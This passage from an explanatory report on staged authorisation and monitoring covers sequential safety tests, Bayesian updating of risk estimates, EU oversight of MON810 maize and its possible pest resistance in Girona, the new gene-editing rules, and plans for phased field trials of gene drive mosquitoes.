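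Sequential tests control the false alarm rate over a whole series of looks. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review by Pfizer staff, trace them to a method that Abraham Wald developed in 1945. After each batch of data, Wald's test compares how well the data fit two hypotheses: no harm, and a harm of a size chosen beforehand. If the analyst chooses the wrong size, the test may find the harm late or miss it. MaxSPRT, a later version common in vaccine monitoring, uses whatever size fits the data best. If *O* events have occurred and a harmless product would have led to *E*, the test statistic is

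*O* × ln(*O*/*E*) − (*O* − *E*)

when *O* is larger than *E*, and zero otherwise. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain how to set the threshold by simulation. Before monitoring starts, the analyst simulates a large number of harmless products, records the highest value that each reaches over all the planned looks, and picks a threshold that only 5 per cent of them ever exceed. Suppose this threshold is 3. If a harmless product would lead to 10 events, then 18 events give a value of 2.6 and no alarm, while 20 events give 3.9 and an alarm.

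Some newer methods do not require a planned number of looks at the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them in terms of betting. An analyst starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis of no harm, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. A regulator that acts only when the analyst's money reaches 20 units therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, however often it looks. In a simulation in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), repeated looks with an ordinary test gave false alarms in 16 per cent of 10,000 runs, while a cautious newer method gave none.

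The stricter standard that provides this protection also lowers detection power unless the team collects more data. The tests can also fail if the records change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the tests usually assume data from earlier looks stay the same, but hospitals and insurers often add or correct entries later.

### Finding the cause of a change

Sequential tests deal only with errors due to chance. If the company happened to sow its seed on farms with poor soil, earthworms would be scarcer there whatever effect the bacterium had, and more counts would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

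Schuemie and colleagues measured how much this kind of bias matters. They took 93 medical problems that experts did not believe the 2009 swine flu vaccine could cause, such as a bruised toe, and looked for increases after vaccination in American health records, so any alarm was presumably false. When they compared vaccinated people with patients from the year before, 28 per cent of the problems they could analyse raised an alarm over nine monthly checks. A sequential test reduced this to 18 per cent. A correction for bias, based on how far the estimates for the other unrelated problems were from zero effect, reduced it to 11 per cent, and both together reduced it to 5 per cent. When they instead compared each person's health after vaccination with the same person's health at other times, the rate was only 4 per cent without any correction. In this case the choice of comparison mattered more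 than the choice of test. A team monitoring bean fields could use the same method by also counting species that the bacterium cannot reach. If those decline too, something else is probably responsible.

The problem is harder outdoors, because the same conditions may affect both where an organism spreads and what happens there. If damp soil suits both the bacterium and earthworms, for example, earthworms may stay plentiful where the bacterium is common and hide the damage it does. Hayes and colleagues make several recommendations for designing the monitoring:

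- Sample places with different levels of exposure, and cover the full range of any factor known to affect exposure, such as the wealth of a village.
- Choose sites at random but spread them evenly over the area, because neighbouring sites partly repeat the same information.
- Include only those additional variables already known to have a strong effect, since each further one can make a real change harder to detect.
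- Compare possible designs on simulated releases beforehand, including releases in which the organism sometimes jumps a long distance.

Even a well-designed survey may need a follow-up experiment to show how the technology caused the change, and regulators can't count on getting one. Of the 18 vaccine monitoring studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, only six included a more rigorous study to check the first results. A trigger for a pause should therefore not require proof that the technology caused the change.

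### Updating the model and choosing the next stage

Once the results are in, the modellers use Bayesian statistics to combine them with the original prediction. They treat the prediction as a probability distribution, called the prior, and adjust it as evidence arrives. The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for the rate of a rare event. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after *r* events in *n* cases it becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*).

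Suppose the company's model predicts that 1 in 1,000 seed handlers will have a severe reaction, and the modellers are as sure of this as if they had seen one such reaction among 1,000 people. Their prior is Beta(1, 999). After 5,000 people have handled the seed without a severe reaction, the updated distribution is Beta(1, 5999), with a mean of 1 in 6,000. Five reactions would have left the mean at 1 in 1,000, and more than five would have raised it.

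The updated estimate depends heavily on how sure the modellers were at the start. A more confident modeller might choose Beta(10, 9,990), which has the same mean, and the data from the same 5,000 people would then lower the estimate only to 1 in 1,500. A much less confident one might choose Beta(0.1, 99.9), and the estimate would fall to 1 in 51,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that even priors intended to be neutral can give very different results when no events have occurred.

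Winkler and colleagues advise analysts to use everything they know, and to report the full range of uncertainty instead of one deliberately cautious figure. A figure that is cautious in one calculation can mislead in the next. They describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. With the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate, the chance that the baby had the disorder was 1.8 per cent, compared with their best estimate of 5.3 per cent. In a staged authorisation, the company also has an interest in choosing a favourable prior. The regulator can reduce this problem by fixing the prior before the release and also asking for results under a more sceptical one.

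The updated distribution also shows how large the next stage can be. With Beta(1, *b*), the probability that none of the next *m* people has a reaction is *b*/(*b* + *m*). After 5,000 people without a reaction, this is 86 per cent for the next 1,000 people but only 11 per cent for the next 50,000. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies similar reasoning to aircraft. About 1,000 test flights can give enough confidence in a small fleet for the first six months, though not in the type's safety over its whole service life, which for the Airbus A320 series already exceeded 62 million flights. Six months without failures can then justify a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies the same approach to driverless cars and calls it "confidence bootstrapping".

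Evidence from one stage counts for less if the next takes place under different conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of driverless cars that have completed 200 test scenarios in a new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in their safety only from 84 to 90 per cent. Further scenarios from the old setting would raise confidence very little, because its limit depends partly on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

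The regulator has to decide what earthworm results would justify expanding the release, as well as what results would require a pause. If it wants 95 per cent confidence that the real fall is below 25 per cent before expanding, the observed fall has to be below about 10 per cent. An observed fall above 17 per cent triggers a pause. Between those figures, the release should stay at its present size while the team collects more data. A regulator who asked only whether the fall differed significantly from zero could record an observed fall of 14 per cent as "no effect", although the real fall might be as large as 29 per cent.

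Each comparison should use the original baseline, because a series of small, acceptable losses can add up to a large one. If four stages each reduced earthworm numbers by 10 per cent from the level before, the total fall would be 34 per cent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) makes this point about AI systems that change their own instructions, and also requires fresh data for each decision. Similarly, modellers who have used one stage's results to correct a model need the next stage's results to test it.

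If the results stay good, monitoring will eventually end or shrink. Hayes and colleagues recommend agreeing on an exit strategy that sets out how long a release must go without visible harm before monitoring can stop. They want the people affected to take part in this decision, because it involves social and economic judgements as well as evidence.

### What monitoring can correct and what it may miss

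Using monitoring data to correct a model works best when the model has the right structure but a wrong number. If the modellers assumed that the released bacterium would die within two months, but soil samples still contain it after six, they can change that figure and produce a better forecast.

A mechanism missing from the model is much harder to find. Suppose the bacterium also kills a fungus that helps hedgerow trees take up water. The earthworm counts could match the forecast perfectly while the trees, which nobody was measuring, declined. A missing mechanism can also go unnoticed when modellers adjust another number to fit the data. If earthworms declined because farmers who bought the coated seed stopped rotating their crops, the modellers could match the counts by making the bacterium more toxic in the model. The forecast would then fail in a district where farmers kept rotating.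 Predicting several steps on the causal path helps to expose such mistakes. Here, soil samples would show too few bacteria to explain the loss of earthworms.

Slow effects can appear after monitoring has ended. Abram and colleagues note that changes in the balance between predators and prey may take several generations to appear. They suggest frequent monitoring over a short period for short-lived species, and less frequent monitoring over a longer period for longer-lived ones. In medicine, Gandhi and colleagues similarly consider rapid monitoring well suited to reactions soon after vaccination, but less suited to kidney damage or cancer, which may take months or years to develop.

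The calculations also miss effects of scale, because the rule of three and the Beta formula both assume that the risk to each person or field does not depend on how many others are exposed. If the bacterium causes harm only when it is present in half the fields of a valley, finding no harm in 5,000 scattered fields puts no upper limit on the risk of that harm.

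## Genetically modified crops in the European Union: the step-by-step rule

Staging entered European law on genetically modified organisms long before the debate about gene drives. Under the "step by step" principle in the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), developers gradually reduce an organism's containment and increase the scale of its release, "but only if evaluation of the earlier steps" shows that they can safely take the next step. The principle appears in the directive's preamble, which guides how regulators and courts read the law but creates no duties of its own. The articles apply the principle through two main decisions, one on field trials and one on sale.

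Part B of the directive covers field trials. The developer applies to the country where the trial will take place, submitting a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan, and may start only with written consent. If new information about a risk appears during the trial, that country's authority can change, suspend or end it. Afterwards, the developer must report what the trial showed about risks to health and the environment.

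Part C covers sale. The developer applies to one member state, but because the consent is valid throughout the Union, the other states and the Commission can object. The application must include the results of earlier trials. The consent lasts at most ten years and can set conditions for particular regions or ecosystems, which would make them modules. It must include a monitoring plan with general surveillance and, if necessary, case-specific monitoring. To renew the consent, a company must apply nine months before it expires and submit the monitoring results.

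Consent for sale is the last step. Farmers can then sow the crop on any area, as long as they keep to the conditions, so the crop can go from trial plots to the whole Union in one step. Consent is limited to ten years, but a company that has applied for renewal may keep selling beyond that until it receives a final decision.

Changing a consent can also take five months, even if no country objects. When new evidence of a risk arrives, the national authority has 60 days to propose a change, the Commission has 30 days to circulate the proposal, and other countries then have 60 days to object. The company must still act at once to protect health and the environment, and any country can provisionally ban the crop on its own territory.

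### What assessors predicted about MON810

MON810 is a maize that produces Cry1Ab, an insecticidal protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The protein protects the plant against the caterpillars of two moths, the European corn borer and the Mediterranean corn borer. The Commission authorised cultivation of MON810 in 1998, under an earlier directive. In EFSA's latest review of the crop, *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, Messéan, Devos and colleagues (2026) report that farmers grew it on 70,317 hectares in 2024, almost all in Spain and the rest in Portugal. The area had grown by 46 per cent in a year, and this expansion required no new authorisation.

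One predicted problem was that the pests would become resistant. The plan for delaying this assumes that a caterpillar needs two copies of a resistance gene to survive on MON810. As long as the gene is rare, nearly all insects that carry it have only one copy, and the plant's high dose of Cry1Ab kills them. The few with two copies survive, but if conventional maize grows nearby, they will mostly mate with the many susceptible moths from it, and their offspring will have only one copy. Farmers with more than five hectares of MON810 must therefore plant a refuge of conventional maize.

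The other prediction concerned butterflies and moths that are not pests. Their caterpillars eat maize pollen that drifts onto wild plants at the edge of a field. In EFSA's models, only species with very high sensitivity to Cry1Ab were at risk. Nobody has identified such a species, but researchers have tested few non-pest species. As a precaution, EFSA recommended keeping MON810 at least 20 metres from protected habitats where sensitive species might live.

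### Monitoring for resistance

Case-specific monitoring covers the refuges and the insects. In a 2024 survey of 250 Spanish farmers, 196 of the 204 who needed a refuge had planted one. Portuguese inspectors visited ten farms and found all of them compliant. The Spanish survey provides less information about clusters of small fields, which may together exceed five hectares even though no single farmer has to plant a refuge.

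To test the insects, contractors collect caterpillars near MON810 fields in north-eastern Spain, raise them to adulthood and expose their offspring to a dose of Cry1Ab that should stop more than 99 per cent of susceptible caterpillars from moulting. The 2024 results were:

| | European corn borer | Mediterranean corn borer |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillars collected | 458 | 1,732 |
| Adults whose offspring they tested | 166 | 1,036 |
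| Offspring exposed to Cry1Ab | 1,716 | 3,324 |
| Share that did not moult | 99.5 per cent | 95.4 per cent |
| Stated detection limit for the resistance gene's frequency | 7.8 per cent | 3.1 per cent |

EFSA wants the tests to be able to detect a resistance gene at a frequency of 3 per cent. The tests for the European corn borer have not met this standard since the present method began in 2016. In 2024, collectors visited 36 sites for that species and found enough caterpillars at only four.

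Even the stated limits overstate how reliably the samples would detect the gene. Both equal 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of adults sampled. At that frequency, a sample of *N* insects contains an average of one with two copies of the gene, but has only a 63 per cent chance of containing any. If the true frequency were 3 per cent, 9 insects in 10,000 would have two copies. A sample of 166 would then have about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 1,036 about a 61 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance would require about 3,300 insects.

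EFSA has recommended a more sensitive method, the F₂ screen, since 2018. Researchers start a separate family from each wild-caught female and mate her offspring with one another. If either parent carried one resistant copy of the gene, about one in sixteen of the grandchildren will have two and survive the test. Each family tests four parental copies of the gene, so the 100 families that EFSA recommends as a minimum would test 400. If 3 per cent of copies were resistant, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. The company agreed to use the method for the Mediterranean corn borer from 2025, but EFSA wants it used for both species.

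The most serious warning came from outside the routine tests. *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues, 2023) found no sign of resistance in the 2021 laboratory results, but reported unexpected damage to MON810 in a field trial in the province of Girona. The company has sampled Girona every year since. The share of Mediterranean corn borers that did not moult there fell from 95.7 per cent in 2022 to 93.1 in 2023 and 91.8 in 2024. In 2024, two caterpillars from one Girona cage also survived ten days on MON810 leaves, although neither completed its development. Tests on their relatives also suggested a resistance gene, but an infection then destroyed the colony.

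The company did not see this as evidence of resistance, because it found no trend in the region-wide results since 2016. EFSA replied that resistance can emerge locally, so each zone needs its own comparison. The series has only three yearly values, and related caterpillars from the same cages are not independent observations. But all three values are below the expected 99 per cent, and the field damage also suggests resistance. In their 2026 review, Messéan and colleagues conclude that resistance may be evolving in Girona, though nobody has confirmed it.

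### Butterflies, farmers and an unexpected weed

Nobody has tested the model's prediction about butterflies in a comparable way. The company's 2024 report contained no specific information on harm to non-pest butterflies and moths, or on whether farmers had kept the 20-metre distance recommended because of the model. Spanish authorities looked into requiring the distance and concluded that they could not do so in practice. They lacked data on where sensitive species live, and no law requires the distance or bans modified crops from protected areas.

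The remaining form of monitoring is general surveillance, which Monsanto began in 2005 although the original authorisation did not require it. It relies mainly on a questionnaire for farmers, who have completed more than 4,100 since 2006. In 2024, 38 per cent of the Spanish farmers approached responded, and the 250 surveyed managed about 6 per cent of the area under MON810.

Such a survey can detect only effects that farmers notice and report. Suppose MON810 made cattle ill on one farm in twenty, and half of the affected farmers noticed and reported it. A survey of 250 farmers would almost certainly produce at least one report. If MON810 instead made butterflies scarcer on one farm in twenty, perhaps one affected farmer in a hundred would notice and mention it. The chance of at least one report would then be about 12 per cent a year. Over eighteen years and 4,100 questionnaires, it would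 rise to 87 per cent, but one or two remarks in that time would be unlikely to prompt an investigation. EFSA also finds that the questionnaire collects too little information on surrounding habitats and wildlife.

The other sources have similar gaps. Farmers made 436 complaints through the seed companies' complaint system in 2024, and the companies attributed none of them to the insect resistance trait. But 86 per cent of the farmers who reported high numbers of corn borers could not tell the two species apart. The company searched the literature, found 455 publications and judged five relevant. Spain examined its existing schemes for monitoring pollinators and found none suitable, because they do not record where maize grows and cannot link a change to MON810.

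The spread of teosinte, a wild relative of maize, as a weed in maize fields in north-eastern Spain offers a better test than a hypothetical change in the environment. Several research groups have argued that teosinte could cross with MON810 and acquire the insecticidal trait. EFSA considers the risk negligible because harm would require an unlikely series of events, and surveys by the Spanish authorities have found no such hybrids in the field. But the farmer questionnaire still has no question about teosinte and the literature search does not include the word, although EFSA has asked for both since 2021.

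### What the monitoring changed

Monitoring has led to changes in how monitoring is done. The company revised its questionnaire in 2022, added Girona to its sampling and agreed to the F₂ screens. Even these changes came slowly. *Annual post‐market environmental monitoring (PMEM) report* (Naegeli, Birch and colleagues, 2017) repeated EFSA's earlier recommendations on resistance because the method had not changed. In 2026 EFSA still found that the company had not carried out many of its recommendations and had often argued that they were not feasible.

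There is no sign that the results have changed the authorisation. In 2009 EFSA published an opinion on renewing it, but in 2026 EFSA still cited the 1998 decision as the legal basis for growing the crop. Since 2015 governments have been able to keep a modified crop off their territory without new evidence of risk, so a country can withdraw its own module for political reasons, regardless of the monitoring results.

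The Girona results fell below the expected value three years running, but this did not oblige anyone to restrict the crop, and the authorisation has not changed. EFSA wants every such result to lead to further investigation, and since 2023 it has asked the company to specify what it would do if resistance were confirmed. Without those commitments, a result below the 99 per cent figure does not trigger any set response. Delay matters because resistance genes could remain in the moths long after a ban had removed the crop. Farmers buy new maize seed each year, so a ban could clear the fields within a season.

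EFSA's latest review also proposes the missing link between models and monitoring. After each F₂ screen, the company would rerun its model of how resistance evolves, using the new gene frequency and current figures for the area sown and the refuges planted. The result would help decide when to screen again. Yann Devos, the lead author of the 2021 recommendations, co-wrote the review.

### Two readings of the record

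The developers regard the record as evidence of safety. Bertho, Schmidt and colleagues, who worked for Monsanto and the German company BioMath, pooled questionnaires covering 2,627 fields in eight countries from 2006 to 2015 and found no unexpected adverse effects (*Results from ten years of post-market environmental monitoring*, 2020). EFSA has reached the same conclusion year after year, with the help of the literature searches.

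On a more sceptical reading, the annual reports found no harm to wildlife partly because hardly anyone looked for it. Abram and colleagues observe that monitoring of modified crops has mostly tracked whether they still control pests, while methods for detecting environmental harm remain inconsistent and often qualitative.

Each reading is right about a different kind of harm. If MON810 had often made livestock ill or caused conspicuous problems on farms, thousands of questionnaires would probably have shown it. But the questionnaires provide very little evidence about whether moths at field edges have declined moderately. The case that such a decline is unlikely still rests mainly on the models from before and during cultivation, not on the years of monitoring.

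EFSA now proposes to drop the questionnaires and rely on a better complaint system and literature searches. Wildlife monitoring would lose little, since the questionnaires were poor at detecting effects on wildlife. But EFSA acknowledges that it cannot yet judge how well the complaint system works, and farmers are no more likely to complain about a decline in moths than to mention it in a questionnaire.

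### The new rules for gene-edited plants

In June 2026 the Union adopted separate rules for plants made by altering existing DNA or by adding genes only from plants that breeders could cross with them. According to the *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. MON810 stays under the old law because it contains a bacterial gene. The Commission has also proposed a European Biotech Act, whose first part, published in December 2025, deals mainly with health.

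The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 contains plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, judged by the kind, size and number of their genetic changes. These plants are exempt from the law on genetically modified organisms, so they need neither that law's step-by-step consent nor its monitoring plan. Developers must obtain Category 1 status before any field trial in the Union, since it depends on the plant's DNA rather than its behaviour in a field. Plants designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify for Category 1.

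The case for this exemption is that regulators do not stage the release of conventionally bred plants with similar changes. This relies on a prediction that similar DNA means similar risk, which the new rules do not require anyone to test for each plant. Labelled seed and a public register will at least make the plants traceable if a problem appears. Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* reports that the Commission will also track the economic, environmental and social effects of gene-edited plants on the market, but it will use the results to review the rules, not to decide the next stage for a particular plant.

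Category 2 contains the remaining plants covered by the regulation. They still need consent for trials and for sale, but authorities may waive environmental monitoring if earlier releases, the risk assessment and the nature of the plant justify it. After the first renewal, consent will normally have no time limit, although authorities can reassess it when new information appears. If they have waived monitoring, they will depend on information that nobody was required to collect.

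## Gene drive mosquitoes: staging a release that spreads by itself

Stopping releases of gene drive mosquitoes might change very little, because the mosquitoes would go on breeding and some designs would keep spreading from village to village. MON810, by contrast, would disappear from Europe's fields within a season if seed sales stopped. Nobody has yet released gene drive mosquitoes outdoors, but developers and health agencies have detailed plans to do so in stages. The main difficulty is that the first stage may already amount to a full release.

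### How a gene drive spreads

Connolly, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive*, describe homing, the most studied gene drive mechanism. The developer inserts the drive at a chosen point on one chromosome. The drive contains a gene for an enzyme that cuts DNA and a guide that directs the enzyme to the same point on the partner chromosome. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the enzyme cuts the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive from the first chromosome. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all offspring inherit it instead of half.

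Developers want to use gene drives in two ways. A suppression drive disrupts a gene that females need to breed. Females with one copy of the drive are fertile and those with two are sterile, so the population shrinks as the drive becomes common. A modification drive carries an extra gene that hinders the malaria parasite inside the mosquito, and should leave the number of mosquitoes roughly unchanged.

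A simple model shows how fast a drive can take over. Let *q* be the share of chromosomes in the population that carry it, and let *c* be the fraction of cases in which homing succeeds. If mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does its carriers no harm, the share in the next generation is

*q* + *cq*(1 − *q*).

Starting from 1 per cent, this gives:

| Generations after release | Drive frequency with 95 per cent homing | Females with two copies, with 95 per cent homing | Drive frequency with 50 per cent homing |
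|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per cent | almost none | 1 per cent |
| 3 | 7 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 5 | 25 per cent | 6 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 7 | 65 per cent | 43 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 10 | over 99 per cent | over 99 per cent | 41 per cent |

A generation of malaria mosquitoes takes about a month or less, so ten generations fit within a year. Real spread would be slower because the model leaves out dry seasons, travel between villages, mutations that stop the enzyme from cutting, and any harm to the carriers, including the sterility that a suppression drive causes.

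The drives closest to field trials are low-threshold drives, which can spread from a very small release. With 95 per cent homing, the number of copies of a rare drive multiplies by 1.95 each generation. Even if carriers left 40 per cent fewer offspring, the number would still grow by 17 per cent each generation (1.95 × 0.6 = 1.17). A threshold-dependent drive spreads only where its frequency is above a certain level. If that level were 30 per cent, the drive would spread in a village where a release raised its frequency to 40 per cent, but die out in the next village, where stray arrivals made up 5 per cent of the population.

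Other designs spread only for a limited time. In a split drive, the gene for the cutting enzyme sits elsewhere in the genome and passes to only half of the offspring. That gene tends to fade from the population, and the drive then stops spreading.

### Phases without clear boundaries

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends testing modified mosquitoes in four phases, with a new risk assessment before each. Connolly and colleagues, who include developers of the leading drives, propose dividing the second phase in two:

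| Phase | Setting | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratories and indoor cages | Does the mosquito work as designed, and is it safe enough to release? |
| 2A | First small releases | Does the drive become more common and spread? |
| 2B | Small releases | Do the mosquitoes become scarcer, or worse at transmitting malaria? |
| 3 | Larger open releases | Do fewer people catch malaria? |
| 4 | Use after adoption | Does it keep working, and do harms appear? |

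Most products move to the next phase only when somebody releases more of them, but a low-threshold drive can spread into a wider area without further releases. WHO therefore accepts that no practical line separates phase 2 from the later phases for these drives, and that field testing is better understood as a spectrum of expanding releases. A regulator who refused phase 3 could forbid new releases but could not confine the drive to the phase 2 villages.

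The phase 2A test adds to the problem because the drive passes by spreading on its own, so by the time it passes, the regulator has lost much of its control over what happens next. The result also comes before most of the evidence about harm. In the simple model, only 6 per cent of females are sterile when the drive has reached a quarter of chromosomes, so the population has hardly begun to fall and few effects on other species could have appeared. Two generations later, the drive is on about two thirds of chromosomes. On the earlier arithmetic, staging in this situation delays a release without preventing the damage.

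Connolly and colleagues suggest that developers could seek provisional approval for the whole sequence of phases at the start. Good genetic results in phase 2A would activate the later phases, for which teams would already be collecting baseline data. Regulators would therefore have to consider the full programme before the first release. But expansion under this proposal depends on the drive working, so a regulator would have to add its own conditions about harm.

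WHO review is a later checkpoint with similar limits. Before United Nations agencies can use a drive against malaria, WHO must assess its safety, its quality and the evidence that it reduces disease. A negative review would stop those agencies from paying for further releases, but would not remove the drive from places it had already reached.

The developers reply that governments already accept irreversible releases. Connolly and colleagues cite a South American wasp that scientists released 125 times in 22 African countries between 1981 and 1995, and that controlled a cassava pest. They also cite mosquitoes that researchers first released on the Australian mainland carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that spreads through mosquito populations and blocks dengue. Approval did not depend on isolation or reversibility in either case. Regulators relied on risk assessment before release, so these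 cases are precedents for a single approval more than for staged approval. They are also limited evidence of safety, because long-term monitoring of other species after such releases has been very rare.

### Checking the forecast of spread

Before the first release, modellers rely on laboratory data about the drive and field data about ordinary mosquitoes. *A target product profile for a rapid diagnostic test* (Verma, Verkuijl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can reliably measure the fitness of gene drive mosquitoes only in the field, once the drive has entered the wild population. The first release therefore has to test several parts of the forecast.

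Connolly and colleagues propose checking the homing rate by catching pregnant females and counting how many of their offspring carry the drive. If one parent has a single copy, 97.5 per cent of the offspring should inherit it when homing succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but only 75 per cent when it succeeds half the time. Repeated samples at the release site then show how fast the drive's frequency is rising. After five generations, the predicted frequency is 25 per cent at the higher homing rate and 7 per cent at the lower, a difference that a sample of 100 mosquitoes would easily reveal. Correcting the model would improve the estimate of when the drive will reach other villages, but would not delay its arrival.

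How far the drive has spread is harder to monitor. In an illustration by Connolly and colleagues, a trial team divides the area around the release village into rings 5 kilometres wide and samples along lines running outwards. The team assumes that the drive spreads 20 kilometres a year and that the trial lasts two years, so it places the untreated comparison sites in the ninth ring, about 40 kilometres out. If the drive spread 30 kilometres a year instead, it would reach those sites after about 16 months, leaving the trial with no untreated sites for its last eight months. The team unexpectedly finds the drive in the seventh ring and adds sampling sites in the eighth and ninth.

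Such a discovery depends on catching the first few carriers. Verma and colleagues set out what a cheap field test would have to achieve for local people to use it. At a minimum, it should recognise 60 per cent of drive carriers when users test mosquitoes one at a time. If 5 per cent of mosquitoes carry the drive, testing 100 of them then gives a detection power of

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.6)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

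If only 1 per cent of mosquitoes carry the drive, the chance of detecting it falls to 45 per cent, so it could easily reach a village unnoticed. In the dry season, collectors may catch only a few mosquitoes per village each week, so a sample of 100 could take months.

False alarms also become more likely as more villages are tested. The minimum standard allows one ordinary mosquito in 2,000 to test positive, which gives a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a sample of 100. With samples of that size from 20 villages without the drive, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 per cent. Verma and colleagues therefore want users to confirm each positive result with further tests.

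EFSA's expert panel recommends using models to set clear triggers for management responses to monitoring results (Naegeli, Bresson and colleagues, 2020, *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*). It also recommends monitoring the drive beyond its expected range, and across national borders if necessary. Nobody can yet recall a self-sustaining drive, so the only possible responses would be to stop further releases, use insecticide or warn a neighbouring country. Removing the drive would require a technique that nobody has tested outdoors.

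Researchers are considering several ways to counter a gene drive. They could release mosquitoes with a natural or edited DNA sequence that the drive's enzyme cannot cut. These mosquitoes would have a strong advantage over those made sterile by a suppression drive. Researchers could also release an "anti-drive" that reduces homing. Either method would require a second release of insects meant to spread, with its own uncertainties and need for approval.

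### Choosing which species to watch

In August 2026, Abram and colleagues published the most detailed scheme so far for monitoring the ecological effects of gene drive mosquitoes. Three of the seven authors work at the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, an American charity that convened the developers behind the 2024 trial proposals. The scheme is mainly for early, small trials of low-threshold drives in Africa.

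It begins with pathways to harm, chains of events that lead from the release to damage. For example, a predator that has lost its main prey might eat more of another insect that people depend on. Another possible pathway is horizontal gene transfer, in which the drive passes to an unrelated species without mating. To cause harm, the DNA would have to enter the other species' genome and be inherited, arrive as a complete working unit, become active, and then have a damaging effect. Abram and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because such transfers between complex organisms are rare and seem to occur over evolutionary time. By contrast, they consider it suitable to monitor whether competing mosquitoes replace the target species.

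Teams cannot count every species, so Abram and colleagues suggest ranking the candidates with a system called PRONTI, short for Priority Ranking of Nontarget Invertebrates. Its score can be written as

(*H* × *E* ÷ *R*) × (*S* + *V* + *T*).

The first bracket covers risk, which depends on the hazard the change would pose to the species (*H*), the species' exposure (*E*), and its resilience (*R*). The second covers the species' ecological status (*S*), its value to people (*V*), and how easily a team can monitor it and interpret the results (*T*).

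Suppose a team scores each item from 1 to 5 and compares three animals:

| | *H* | *E* | *R* | *S* | *V* | *T* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another mosquito that breeds in the same pools | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 67.5 |
| A bat that eats mosquitoes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Honeybee | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The mosquito's score is (3 × 5 ÷ 2) × (3 + 1 + 5) = 7.5 × 9 = 67.5. Honeybees are valuable and easy to study, but they score low because the release would hardly affect them. These figures are invented, but a hypothetical ranking by Abram and colleagues also placed mosquitoes with similar breeding sites highest for risk, and honeybees highest for their qualities as an indicator.

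The formula shows the team's judgements so that others can dispute them, but it combines risk and ease of monitoring in one score. If the other mosquito were as hard to monitor as the bat, its score would fall from 67.5 to 37.5, although the risk to it would be the same. Abram and colleagues also plot risk and suitability for monitoring on separate axes, so a species that is at high risk but difficult to count remains visible. The ranking cannot correct for a pathway to harm that the team missed, because a species that nobody expects the release to harm gets a low hazard score.

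### Baselines and the size of effect a trial can detect

Teams must choose the species they will monitor early enough to collect a baseline, and information on biodiversity is still scarce in many African countries. Abram and colleagues recommend starting with the insects that mosquito traps catch by accident. A 21-year collection from mosquito traps in the Florida Keys yielded 98 new distribution records for flies and related insects. Teams could identify many species at once from DNA in their samples if they build a reference library during the baseline period. If time is short, adding sites in different climates can partly replace extra years of counting.

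Even if developers and regulators agree on limits in advance, early trials may detect only very large effects. Suppose beetle numbers vary so much that a typical village has 40 per cent fewer or 65 per cent more beetles than the median village. With three release villages and three comparison villages, an ordinary statistical test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall only if the beetles declined by about 78 per cent. With 20 villages in each group, the test would have the same chance of detecting a fall of about 36 per cent, but 20 release villages would be a lot for a first trial.

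Finding no significant change in phase 2 would therefore rule out an ecological collapse near the release site, but not the loss of a third of the beetles. The test would be too small for regulators to treat that result as evidence that the next release is safe.

Abram and colleagues propose adjusting the monitoring as results arrive. If a species shows no change over the agreed period, the team can stop counting it. If it shows a worrying change, the team counts it more often until numbers have stayed at their earlier level for several reporting periods. They add that serious harm could require stopping releases altogether. But stopping releases would not stop the spread of a low-threshold drive that is already established.

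### Harms that nobody predicted

All this is case-specific monitoring or close to it. EU law also requires general surveillance, but EFSA's panel concluded in 2020 that this "is not useful" for gene drive insects because it does not target any particular indicator or harm. The panel asked for more thorough guidance but did not provide a replacement.

Abram and colleagues propose a compromise they call a "Goldilocks" approach. Besides species on identified pathways to harm, teams could monitor species that are good indicators of ecosystem health and species that matter to local people. This could catch some unexpected effects without monitoring every species. Abram and colleagues also accept that a ranking may produce no good candidates, in which case monitoring might be unwarranted.

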